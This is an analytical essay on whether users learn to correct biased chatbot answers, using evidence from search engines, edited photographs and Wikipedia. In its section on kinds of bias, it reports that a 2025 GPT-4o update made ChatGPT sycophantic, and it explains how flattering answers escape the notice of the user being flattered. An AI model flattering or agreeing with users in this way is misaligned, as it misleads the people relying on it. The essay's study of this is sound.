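# Do users learn to correct for biased AI answers? Evidence from chatbots and the history of search engines

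## The claim that users will adapt to biased AI

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of human writing and use them to produce new text. The user types some text, called a prompt, and the model returns an answer. Some answers are biased, meaning that they systematically favor or disfavor a group of people, a political side or a kind of answer when nothing in the task justifies it.

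The adaptation claim is that biased AI output will become a minor problem, without much outside help, because users will learn to recognise and correct it. Its proponents expect users to notice where the answers lean, word their prompts to get more balanced ones and treat the rest with caution, much as people supposedly learned to do with search engines. Developers and regulators can leave a fair amount of bias in place and wait if the claim is true, but if it is false, waiting will harm people, most of whom won't know it.

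### Who expects users to adapt

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked him whether companies, campaigns or foreign governments might use language models to steer voters. Altman said he was nervous about it but added that "people are able to adapt quite quickly" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He compared the situation to the arrival of Photoshop, "but on steroids". Edited images fooled people for a while, he said, and then people came to understand that an image might be fake.

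Altman's remark was about deliberate manipulation in elections, and he added that the interactivity of chatbots would also call for responsible companies, regulation and public education. The comparison with edited photographs is incomplete, because people can know that photographs are edited without knowing which ones.

Earlier in the hearing, Altman had called users "pretty sophisticated" about where ChatGPT makes mistakes, and said that they check its answers. But he worried that they would use less of their own judgement as the models improved. This worry deserves more attention than it usually gets beside his Photoshop remark, because it suggests that users could become less careful over time. As visible errors become rarer, people have less reason to watch for the others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, raised the separate concern that a model may influence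 people's opinions so subtly that they do not know it is happening.

Two years later Altman sounded less confident about users. On OpenAI's podcast in June 2025, he said that people place a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT, which he found odd because it hallucinates, or makes up false statements. NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much* quoted him as saying, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much." The two statements are compatible, since the 2023 forecast had no date and the 2025 remark concerned factual errors. But by then ChatGPT had been public for two and a half years, with warnings about its inaccuracies on display, and false statements are much easier to catch than bias. If users adapted quickly, one would expect to see it first with factual errors.

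Altman has also explicitly compared chatbots with search engines. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how an ordinary person would learn to use AI well. Altman recalled, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), that as a boy he had a job teaching older people to use Google and could hardly grasp what there was to teach. He said that ChatGPT is easy too, and that once people start using it they find more and more sophisticated things to do with it. He was not very worried about the question, saying "I believe in human creativity and adoption of new things". These remarks are about learning to get value from the tool, and a person can become very good at that without ever noticing which way the answers are biased. Later in the conversation Altman described a fear that is in tension with his optimism. He said that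 with the whole world talking to one model, the model might subtly convince people of something without anyone having intended it. Cowen was less worried, since in his experience as a professor people are pretty hard to persuade.

In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, six days after the release of GPT-4, Altman came closest to claiming that users will adapt to bias itself. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that he was not proud of ChatGPT's bias at launch, that GPT-4 was much better, and that no two people would ever agree that a single model was unbiased on every topic. His remedy was to give users more "granular control" over time. He also said that the world would have to adapt to viral screenshots. If a model is asked the same question 10,000 times and its answers are ranked from best to worst, he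 said, most people see something around number 5,000, but number 10,000 gets the attention on Twitter. Users had begun replying to such screenshots that they had tried the same thing and got a different answer, which Altman took as a sign that "we are building up the antibodies". This kind of adaptation protects the model's reputation from its worst answers, but it does not help someone who reads a typical answer if that answer is also biased.

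Other technology executives have made similar remarks. In November 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said of AI errors that people "have to learn to use these tools for what they're good at" and should not blindly trust them, as the BBC reported in *Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (July 2023), Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, wrote that most people eventually learned to look twice at email scams such as the message from a Nigerian prince. He thought they could learn to do the same with deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings of real people. But by August 2026 he was arguing, in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that the analogy with earlier technological revolutions fails, partly because those took generations. He was talking about jobs, but the claim that users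 will adapt to biased AI also relies on people having time to adjust.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more careful account of how societies absorb a technology. They argue, and restate in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that a long causal chain runs from what AI can do to its effects on society, and that people, firms and governments can intervene at many points along it. Change at most of those points is slow. They do not claim that users will correct for bias. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan lists users' learning curves among the things that limit the speed of adoption. He also includes AI literacy among the things governments should invest in. By this he means knowing how these systems work and fail, and being able to direct and check them. Neither man takes "normal" to mean harmless, and they cite the damage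 from flattering chatbots as an effect that surprised most observers.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically, not because users had learned to choose it themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that high prices and slow connections limited internet use in the 1990s, so people learned to use it productively and safely as their use grew. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, without that gradual period for learning.

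The comparison with search engines can even count against the claim. An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2023) argues that an ordinary search shows people a range of possibilities, which often prompts them to adjust what they are looking for, and gives them links they can use to verify an answer. A chatbot that gives one direct answer removes that chance to learn. If people did get better at searching, the list of links may have been part of the reason.

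None of these people makes a full claim about biased answers, but their remarks make a better case together than any one does alone, and the combined case is the one worth testing. Roughly, the argument is that users don't need to be perfect, because they have a kind of control that newspaper readers never had: they can tell a chatbot to answer differently. One person who finds a prompt that works can share it with thousands. The argument is also that people already allow for the slant of a partisan newspaper or a salesman and can do the same with a chatbot, and that when enough of them complain, the company hears about it.

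### How answers come to lean

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers train the model to assign high probability to text that people wrote, and it generates an answer by adding likely words to the prompt one after another. Training pushes the model to match human writing, which contains its writers' prejudices as well as their grammar and facts.

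Resnik uses the word "nurse" as an example. He takes three statements about nurses to be statistically true at present: they work in healthcare, they tend to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal party. The first is part of what the word means. The second merely happens to be true, and using it does no harm. The third also happens to be true, but a guest who met a couple at the party and guessed from their clothes that the woman was the nurse would be behaving badly. Resnik argues that a model in training has no basis for telling the three apart, because all of them are just patterns in text.

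After this first stage, developers usually refine the model on human judgements. In the simplest version, as Altman explained it to Fridman, raters pick the better of two outputs, and the developers train the model towards the kind the raters prefer. The developer then adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user usually does not see. It might tell the model to answer in the style of Shakespeare, or only in a particular data format. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to treat this instruction "with a lot of authority", in Altman's words. So a user who types "be neutral" is adding to instructions that somebody else wrote.

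Three kinds of bias matter here. Demographic bias is a tendency to favor or disfavor a group of people, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman.

Fridman described a test by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who asked ChatGPT for positive things about Joe Biden and about Donald Trump and got a longer passage on Biden. Peterson then asked for a rewrite at equal length, and ChatGPT failed to produce one. This is weak evidence of political slant because it was a single trial, and Altman pointed out that models of that design are bad at counting characters. It still illustrates how the adaptation claim can fail, since Peterson looked for a bias, believed he had found one, and asked for a correction he did not get.

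Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT so agreeable that some users called it a "yes-man", NDTV reported. After many complaints, Altman admitted that it had become too sycophantic.

Resnik suggests treating harmful bias as the extent to which an output rests on information that ought not to count, a definition that covers all these cases. One can test for it by changing only that information (a job applicant's sex, a politician's party, an opinion the user let slip) and seeing whether the answer changes. Sycophancy is an awkward case for users, because the answer leans towards whoever is asking, and to that person it feels like being right. A demographic or political bias usually leans the same way for everybody, so one user's discovery of it is useful to the next.

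### The five steps

For users to neutralise a bias, several things have to happen, and a failure at one of them can undo success at the others.

1. Noticing: the user sees that an answer leans. A single answer often gives no sign of it. A reference letter for one candidate looks perfectly fair until someone reads the letter that the model would have written for another.
2. Prompt correction: the user instructs the model to be neutral, or to ignore race, and the instruction works. Resnik cautions that a model may give less biased answers when someone asks it directly and keep the bias underneath. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found models that generated flattering descriptions of African Americans and still showed prejudice against their dialect.
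3. Discounting: the user allows for whatever bias remains when deciding how far to believe the answer. The allowance has to go in the right direction and be about the right size, or it becomes a new error.
4. Improving with practice: the user gets better at all this over time. Practice teaches little unless something tells the user when a judgement was wrong, and biased answers rarely come with that information.
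5. Feeding corrections back: users' complaints, ratings and rewritten prompts reach the developers, who use them to change the model.

The early steps multiply. Take an invented example, with numbers chosen only for ease. Suppose that 40% of users notice a certain bias, that half of those know a prompt that corrects it, and that the prompt removes half of the bias. Then the average bias across all users falls by

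0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10,

or 10%. None of the three figures sounds hopeless, and yet nine tenths of the bias is still there. It is also unevenly spread: a fifth of the users get half the bias and everyone else gets all of it.

Improving only one of the three figures has a limited effect. A prompt that removed the bias entirely would bring the reduction in average bias to 20%. If everyone who noticed the bias also knew that prompt, the reduction would reach 40%, but no more, because the other 60% of users see nothing to correct. If the three figures were equal, each would have to be about 79% to cut the average bias in half.

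Discounting helps somewhat. Suppose everyone who notices the bias also discounts half of what is left in the answer. Users who know the prompt then absorb a quarter of the original bias, those who notice but don't know the prompt absorb half, and the rest absorb all of it. The average effect on beliefs falls by 25%, though the largest possible reduction is still 40%.

This calculation is crude and could be wrong in either direction. It may be too pessimistic, because someone who would never have spotted a bias can read about it and copy a correcting prompt from a colleague, so more users may correct for a bias than notice it unaided. It may also be too optimistic, because the people quickest to notice a political slant may be those who already disagree with it. Corrections would then be concentrated among the users who were least likely to absorb the slant.

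If practice raised the rate of noticing bias to 60% and the rate of knowing a good prompt to 70%, and the prompt still removed half the bias, prompting would reduce the bias by 21% overall. Feedback to developers changes the model for everyone, including people who didn't notice the bias. In this example, a developer who used complaints to halve the bias at its source would reduce it more than all the prompting and discounting combined. But that depends on what users complain about and reward, and a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer pushes the model toward more flattery.

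## What people learned about search engines and what they did not

Using a search engine well takes two skills, and people can learn one without the other. The first is getting an answer, which means choosing words, scanning the results and trying again if they miss. The second is judging how the engine selected and ordered those results, including who paid to be near the top and what is missing. Someone who finds a good pair of walking boots in ten seconds is good at getting answers, whether or not she noticed that the top four links were advertisements. The adaptation claim depends mostly on the second skill, because a biased answer usually looks satisfactory. This makes search engines a weaker precedent for the claim than they appear. As a boy, Altman taught older people to use Google, and almost nobody needs such lessons today, but people can search without help and still not know how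 to judge the selection.

### Getting an answer

Search companies log queries, so researchers don't have to rely on people's own accounts of how they search. *Searching the Web* (Spink, Wolfram and colleagues, 2001) analysed more than a million queries to Excite, a popular search engine of the 1990s. Most people typed two or three words and rarely revised them or used the advanced features. Jansen and Spink (2006) compared nine sets of logs from American and European search engines and found that people looked at fewer pages of results over time.

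The advanced features included operators, such as quotation marks around an exact phrase or a minus sign before a word to exclude it. White and Morris (2007) looked for four common operators in 13 weeks of logs from about 586,000 users. Roughly 1% of queries contained any of the four, and fewer than one in ten users typed one during that period.

Searching without operators may have been good sense rather than a failure to learn. When Eastman and Jansen (2003) ran queries on three search engines with and without operators, most operators made no significant difference to the quality of the results. People also changed their approach when they could see that a search had failed. Aula, Khan and Guan (2010) watched people work on easy and hard search tasks, and those who were struggling tried more varied queries and used operators more often.

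*Search Engine Users*, a report for the Pew Internet & American Life Project, found that by 2004, 87% of American searchers said they succeeded most of the time (Fallows, 2005). Meanwhile, search engines were being adapted to handle short, misspelled queries. Cucerzan and Brill (2004), at Microsoft, estimated that 10 to 15% of queries contained a spelling error, and engines began to correct these automatically. Autocomplete also offered to finish the query, which Google estimated in 2018 cut typing by about a quarter.

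In October 2019 Google announced that it was using BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words around it, on about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google's Pandu Nayak gave the example of the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system had not accounted for the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Nayak also said that people often typed "keyword-ese", strings of words they thought the engine would understand, instead of asking the question naturally. People had taught themselves this skill over twenty years, and Google was now making it unnecessary.

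So engineers deserve part of the credit that proponents of the adaptation claim give to users. Similarly, few people used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until the software began choosing the model for them. Search companies also had a good reason to help with failed searches, since someone who can't find a train time may try another engine. They have much less reason to help people notice ads that look like ordinary results, because they earn money when people click on them.

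### Recognising paid results

Sponsored results appear because advertisers pay for them. This bias should be relatively easy to learn about because it has a simple cause that people know from newspapers and television, it affects everybody, and the search engine normally labels it. If users have learned to judge how results reach them, this is most likely to show in how they treat sponsored results.

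The earliest good figures come from Pew's telephone survey of May and June 2004, which reached 2,200 American adults, including 1,399 internet users. Fallows found that 92% of searchers were confident in their ability to search. Only 38% knew that engines showed both paid and unpaid results, and 18% said they could always tell which were which. Yet 45% said they would stop using search engines if they thought the engines were unclear about paid results. Many of these people were presumably already using engines whose paid results they couldn't identify.

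More experienced users were slightly more sceptical of search engines. Among people with six or more years online, 65% called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information, against 73% of people who had been online for less time. Among daily searchers, 64% held this view, against 71% of occasional ones. This might be learning, but the people who went online in the 1990s differed from later arrivals in many other ways. If experience did make people more sceptical, it had little effect on the public as a whole over the next eight years. Pew asked again in 2012, and Purcell, Brenner and Rainie reported that 66% of searchers thought search engines fair and unbiased, compared with 68% in 2004.

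The longest series based on a test comes from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. In the 2024 survey for Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), researchers showed people a page of Google results for "walking boots" and asked why the first four links, which were marked "sponsored", came first. 51% of search engine users answered correctly that the companies had paid. About a quarter thought these were the most popular results, and about a quarter thought they were the most relevant. The share of correct answers was 48% in 2018, when Ofcom first asked the question in this form, and 54% in 2023.

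The best available figure for the following year, 52%, is second-hand. Price (2026) attributes it to Ofcom's 2026 report in *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical*, an article for a publishers' trade association. Ofcom's own press release, *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), does not include the figure, but in it Ofcom warns that the 2026 trends are only "indicative" because it changed its method. The new survey covered 7,533 adults in the autumn of 2025.

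| Fieldwork | Survey | What counted | Share of searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | US, telephone | Saying that one can always tell paid results apart | 18% |
| 2018 | UK, screenshot | Explaining why sponsored links come first | 48% |
| 2023 | UK, screenshot | The same | 54% |
| 2024 | UK, screenshot | The same | 51% |
| 2025 | UK, new survey method | Identifying paid search results | 52% |

The table's figures of 18% and about half are not directly comparable, because the American and British questions measured different things. Pew asked people to judge their own ability, and the 18% counts only those who said they could "always" spot an ad. Ofcom tested people on a single page with the label in plain view. Someone who would have told Pew that she could usually spot an ad might well have passed Ofcom's test. The surveys also covered different countries, and the ads themselves looked different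 in 2004. People may have become better at spotting ads between 2004 and 2018, but these figures cannot establish how much.

The British figures since 2018 are more comparable, and they have barely changed. Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Literacy Research 2024 Technical Report* says the 2024 tests come from 3,081 interviews with members of an online panel. In a random sample of that size, chance can shift a figure near 50% by almost two points either way, and a panel isn't a random sample. Ofcom had also overhauled its research programme in 2021. A three-point difference between 2018 and 2024 could therefore easily appear without any real change.

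Ofcom's scoring is fairly strict, so half the public may not be fooled. Ofcom counted an answer as correct only if the person said that payment was the sole reason the links were at the top. In a similar test, Ofcom showed people an Instagram post in which David Beckham promoted a watch, and 76% recognised it as paid promotion. That test accepted any answer that gave payment as at least part of the reason, so some of the gap between 51% and 76% may come from the scoring. Someone who thinks that a sponsored link is both paid for and relevant is also not badly wrong, because search engines match ads to queries.

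The age pattern is harder to dismiss. In 2024, 59% of over-65s answered the search question correctly, against 37% of those aged 16 to 24. Some of this gap could reflect who takes part. About a fifth of over-65s have no internet at home, and those who join online panels are probably more at ease with the web than others their age. But the youngest adults have used search engines since childhood, so they should do well if long exposure were enough. Price gives 52% for this age group in the 2026 report, the same as for everyone. A real rise of 15 points in one year seems unlikely. The new method, or a mix-up between the age group's figure and the overall one, is a more likely explanation.

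People also don't know which group they are in. In the 2024 survey, 82% of online adults were confident they could recognise advertising online. Four in ten search engine users were confident but got the walking-boots question wrong, and among 16-to-24-year-olds the share was just over half, so these people have no reason to look more carefully next time.

Ofcom also asked search engine users whether a website's appearance in search results means that its information is accurate and unbiased. The share who thought so rose from 20% in 2018 to 23% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, although 62% still gave the sensible answer that some results are accurate and some are not. The increase between 2023 and 2024 came even as the share of internet users who knew that algorithms tailor what they see online rose from 81% to 85%.

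Bill Gates offered email scams as a case of successful learning. In the same 2024 survey, 83% of online adults responded safely to a mock-up of a scam email, down from 88% in 2022 but far better than the result for sponsored links. People hear about scams from friends, banks and the news, and victims eventually find out they were scammed. But someone who buys boots through a sponsored link may never learn that a better pair was further down the page.

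### Trust in the order of results

People can spot an ad just by reading its label. Unpaid results have no label explaining their order, so people have to decide how much weight to give that order. In the classic experiment, *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues gave college students ten search tasks and recorded their eye movements. One group saw Google's results in the normal order, another saw the first two swapped, and a third saw all ten results on the page reversed. The students did not know about the changes.

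The students strongly preferred links near the top, even when the descriptions under those links were less relevant to the task. They looked at the results more carefully when the ranking was worse, but this did not fully make up for it, and they still succeeded less often than students who saw the normal order. They had no way of knowing that the ranking was the problem. Guan and Cutrell (2007) saw much the same in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* when they moved the right result down the page. People took longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for a piece of information rather than a particular website.

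In a Dublin study, *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) built an imitation of Google and asked 30 science students to use it to answer 16 questions about computing, such as who invented Java. All the students believed it was real. When the results were in their normal order, 70% of first clicks went to Google's top-ranked result. When the order was reversed, that result, now at the bottom, got 10%. Google's tenth-ranked result went from 2% of first clicks to 41% when it moved to the top.

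Afterwards, another 14 students ranked a sample of the same results, shown in random order. Their average rankings agreed closely with Google's. So such students could tell good results from bad ones when asked, but mostly did not make the effort during a search. The agreement also means that clicking near the top is normally a sensible habit, since Google's order is usually good and checking all ten results takes time. But users click the same way when the order is bad.

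This habit may not be trust. Keane and colleagues favor satisficing as the explanation, which means stopping at the first result that seems good enough. They note that two of them had earlier found the same preference for top items in plain lists of text. The difference matters for the adaptation claim. People who click at the top because they trust Google might become more careful after some bad experiences or a public scandal. But if people click there to save effort, learning that rankings can be biased will change little, because they never relied on rankings being fair.

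The best evidence for improvement comes from Germany. For *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the Pan experiment in April 2016 with 25 undergraduates, again using normal, swapped and reversed pages. Position still influenced where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance now had more influence on what they clicked. When Google's first choice was at the bottom of the page, it still received about half of the first clicks, compared with about 80% in its usual place. Students spent 37.6 seconds on reversed pages, compared with 16.5 seconds on normal ones.

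Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that searchers may have become more capable over those ten years, but they also give reasons for doubt. Most of the students were studying subjects related to library and information management and may have had courses on web searching, and each group had only about eight people. The participants scored relevance themselves right after each task, whereas Pan's team had used outside judges. The German team considers this an improvement, but it could also inflate the apparent role of relevance, since people may rate a result more highly once they have chosen it. The tasks also had checkable answers, such as the year a clinic opened. A student who clicks on a useless page finds out within seconds, but one who reads three good articles that all favor one side of a dispute doesn't discover the slant that quickly.

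### Rankings that favor a candidate

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested what happens in such a dispute in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, reported in *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015). The American experiments used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, which few participants knew much about. Participants read short descriptions of the two candidates and said whom they preferred. They then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that offered 30 real web pages over five pages of results. One group saw pages favoring Gillard first, another saw pages favoring Abbott first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate. Everyone then stated a preference again.

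People moved towards whichever candidate the ranking favored. In the largest American experiment, with 2,100 participants, the shift was 37.1%, a figure that is easy to misread. Epstein and Robertson calculated it as

(supporters after the search − supporters before) / supporters before,

where a supporter is someone who prefers the candidate that the ranking favors. If 50 people out of 100 preferred that candidate at the start, a shift of 37.1% means that about 69 did at the end. That is 19 percentage points, which is large but only half as large as it sounds.

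Most participants did not notice that the results favored one candidate. When Epstein and Robertson placed a page for the other candidate near the top, participants showed no awareness of the bias. In the large American experiment, the minority who did notice moved at least as far towards the favored candidate as everyone else. This fits poorly with the adaptation claim, which assumes that people who notice a bias discount it. Perhaps some of them concluded that there was probably a good reason for the results to favor one candidate. But the experimenters did not assign people to notice the bias, so the comparison can't establish that noticing had no protective effect.

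Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues later tested that properly in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), an experiment with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Some of them saw an alert that the results were biased. Without an alert the shift was 39.0%. A simple alert reduced it to 22.1%, and a more detailed one to 13.8%. The 50 supporters above would become about 70 with no alert, 61 with the simple alert and 57 with the detailed one. People who saw alerts also spent more time on results further down. Only alternating the pages for the two candidates removed the effect entirely.

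These results give the adaptation claim some support, because people who learn of a bias correct for it in the right direction. But they corrected too little, even though the warning was accurate and appeared while they were searching. About a third of the original shift remained with the better alert, and more than half with the simpler one. Ordinary searchers get no such alert and have to rely on a general sense that search engines may be biased.

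The size of the effect outside the laboratory is much less certain. Americans with no stake in an Australian election are about as easy to sway as voters can be. They had only one source of information, and they stated their preference minutes after reading it. Real voters have months to decide, a history with a party, and relatives with opinions. The Indian experiment used voters in an ongoing election, and the shift was smaller. All of these experiments tested what a biased ranking could do, not whether Google actually favors candidates.

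A pre-registered experiment by Draws and colleagues (2021), with its analysis fixed in advance, raised a more basic doubt. They showed people with mild opinions on five debated topics a set of results that was balanced overall, and varied only how far the order favored one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they had read. The two findings may be compatible. With 30 results on five pages, the order largely determines what a person reads in 15 minutes, but with a short list people may read from both sides anyway. If so, seeing a mixture of pages protects people, and lateral reading, which means leaving a source to see what others say about it, would help more than examining the page more closely.

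### What image searches teach

Most image searches contain no visible argument. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google's image results for various occupations with American employment figures. Women made up 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives. In an experiment with altered results, the mix of men and women slightly changed people's estimates of the proportion of men and women in an occupation.

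In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main languages of dozens of countries. The greater a country's gender inequality by standard measures, the more men appeared in its results. This correlation between countries could have several causes. Vlasceanu and Amodio wanted to know whether such results influence the people who see them.

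In a set of experiments, 395 people were asked about occupations that hardly anyone could picture, such as peruker, or wigmaker. Participants first guessed whether a peruker was more likely to be a man or a woman, and tended to say a man. They then saw what looked like image results for the job. Some saw mostly men, following the pattern of highly unequal countries, while others saw a balanced set, following the pattern of more equal ones. The first group kept their assumption, and the second moved away from it. The images also influenced whom participants would hire for the job.

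The effect is easier to detect with obscure occupations because the participants had no knowledge to compare with the pictures. Pictures probably have less influence on people's idea of a nurse or a plumber. But people search most about subjects they know least about, where they have nothing to check the results against. Better search skills would not have helped, since "person" is already as neutral as a query can be. Users could add "woman", but only if they already suspected that women were missing from the results.

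### Who corrected search

Search engines label paid results largely because of complaints to a regulator. In 2001 a consumer group, Commercial Alert, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that several engines were mixing paid listings into their results without clearly saying so. The commission took no formal action against the companies, but in June 2002 its staff wrote to search engines advising them to disclose paid placement clearly and conspicuously. In Pew's survey two years later, 62% of searchers still did not know that search engines showed both paid and unpaid results.

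In June 2013 the commission's staff wrote again, because paid results had become harder to tell from the rest. They cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognise the top ads as distinct from ordinary results. They advised search engines to mark ads with visible background shading, a prominent border, or both, and to put a clear text label where people would read it before the ad. Soon afterwards, Google instead replaced the shaded background with a small "Ad" label. It changed the label's colour and style several times, and from 2022 used the word "Sponsored" instead. Someone who had learned in 2010 to recognise ads by their tinted background could no longer do so a few years later. That may be one reason why the British figures have stayed flat, though Ofcom did not test it.

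Regulators still ask for design changes rather than rely on users to learn from experience. Ofcom's *How to promote Media Literacy* (June 2026) recommended that online services explain in plain language how their systems choose content, and offer a "why am I seeing this?" prompt. These recommendations are not binding. Ofcom notes that few people change default content settings even when prompted, and it asks services to evaluate what works.

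Pressure to fix racist and sexist search results came from critics. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the information scholar Safiya Noble describes how a Google search for "black girls" around 2010 returned pornography at the top. She wrote about it publicly, and by August 2012 Google had changed its algorithm and pornography no longer led the results for that phrase. It is hard to know how much her criticism contributed to the change. By her account, searches about Latina and Asian girls still returned sexualised results. Many people must have seen the original results for "black girls", and some were surely shocked. They could get better pages by adding words to their own queries, but anyone else who typed the original phrase would still see the same results.

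A search engine can learn from what its users do, but their clicks are not a reliable measure of which results are good. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". Keane and colleagues warn that a page that starts near the top gets clicks because of its position, and that those clicks can keep it there.

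Google's image results for "CEO" also came to include more women after Kay and her colleagues published their figures. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah tested this improvement by adding a country's name to the query, as in "CEO United States". The addition should make little or no difference to the balance of men and women, but it brought strong gender bias back on Google and on the Chinese, Korean and Russian engines Baidu, Naver and Yandex. Feng and Shah could not inspect the engines to find out why. The most likely explanation is that the companies had corrected the results for the queries critics complained about, or similar ones, and left the underlying ranking largely unchanged. Feng and Shah proposed three methods of reordering the images to restore the balance, but the companies that run the engines would have to adopt them because all three change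 the ranking.

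## Edited photographs, Wikipedia and automated aids

The adaptation claim has other possible precedents besides search engines. Altman's own comparison was with Photoshop, and a proponent could also point to Wikipedia or to the automated aids that pilots and doctors have used for decades. Users of all these tools know that errors occur, but they differ widely in what they have learned to do about them.

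### Photographs

Almost everyone knows that people edit photographs. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) tested whether viewers can tell which ones are fake. In the study, 707 online volunteers each viewed ten photos, five originals and five that Nightingale had altered, for example by whitening someone's teeth, removing part of a bridge, or flipping a face so that the light fell on the wrong side. The volunteers could look for as long as they liked and typically took half a minute per photo.

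Participants classified 66% of the photos correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They were right about 72% of the originals but only 60% of the edited photos. Those who spotted an edited photo then had to point to the edit on a grid. They located it 45% of the time, compared with 24% by chance.

In a second experiment, 659 people saw new photos, and everyone had to mark where an edit might be, even if they thought there was none. They correctly judged 65% of the edited photos but only 58% of the originals. People were more suspicious than in the first experiment, and their overall score was slightly lower, at 62%.

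Signal detection theory separates suspicion from skill. Let H be the share of edited photos that people call edited, and F the share of originals that they wrongly call edited. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. The first number, d′, measures skill. It is zero for someone who guesses and about 2 for someone who gets 84% of both kinds right. The second, c, is positive for people who lean towards calling photos real and negative for people who lean towards calling them fake. Between the two experiments c went from 0.16 to −0.07, while d′ fell from 0.80 to 0.56. The fall in skill may only mean that the new photos were harder, but there is no sign that searching for edits made people better at recognising them.

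In the first experiment, however, people who believed that more than 70% of the photos they see are edited detected slightly more of the fakes, without mistaking more originals for fakes. Nightingale and colleagues wanted to see this small effect replicated before drawing conclusions. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven later experiments on clues that could in principle expose a fake. People did better when the errors were larger, but detection was still poor.

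Recent results for AI-generated images look much better at first. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on a mix of real portraits and portraits made in July 2025 by two leading image generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) breaks down the same data and gives nearly equal accuracy for real photos (85.7%) and AI images (84.7%). This means that people could tell the two apart and did not score well just by answering "AI" every time, which would have been right for two-thirds of the portraits.

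Some of that skill may come from experience. People who reported seeing more AI content did somewhat better, and accuracy fell with age, by about six points per decade on phones and two on computers. But in Ofcom's test of sponsored results, the youngest adults did worst. Perhaps young people more often find out that a picture was fake because commenters point it out, whereas nobody comments on a sponsored link.

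The 85% figure depends heavily on the pictures. Pavão chose difficult cases for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), half of them from the generator Midjourney, and his 165 users got 54% right. Those who tried again improved little. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people identified 58% of AI images of everyday scenes but only 40% of those of more unusual scenes, mistaking most of the latter for real photographs. After seeing a few examples, people in that study improved from 42% to 56% on AI images and from 78% to 82% on real ones. Both figures rose, as we would expect if people had learned to tell the two apart. A warning alone seems to do less. Kim and Kim cite a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues on deepfake videos, in which neither raising awareness nor paying for correct answers improved detection.

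What people learn may also go out of date. Many of Kim and Kim's participants looked for a painting-like appearance or odd textures, which the makers of image generators are trying to remove. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes an experiment by Högemann and colleagues in which detection fell substantially for images from more advanced generators.

Even 85% accuracy is less useful than it sounds when fakes are uncommon. Suppose that 100 of the next 1,000 portraits someone sees are AI-generated. At the rates Kim and Kim measured, she will correctly call about 85 of them fake, but she will also reject about 129 of the 900 real photographs. About three in five of the pictures she calls fake will be real. Knowing that pictures can be fake is still useful, because it can prompt her to ask where a picture came from. But if she uses that knowledge only to judge pictures by eye, she will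 reject more real ones as she catches more fakes.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a better precedent for the adaptation claim, since its users did correct it. In 2005, four years after Wikipedia began, the journalist Jim Giles and his colleagues at the journal Nature sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without saying which was which. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* reported that, across 42 pairs, the experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three. Each encyclopedia also had four serious errors. Britannica published a long objection, but Nature (2006) rejected its accusations and stood by the result. The test covered only science, where slant is less of a problem than in politics.

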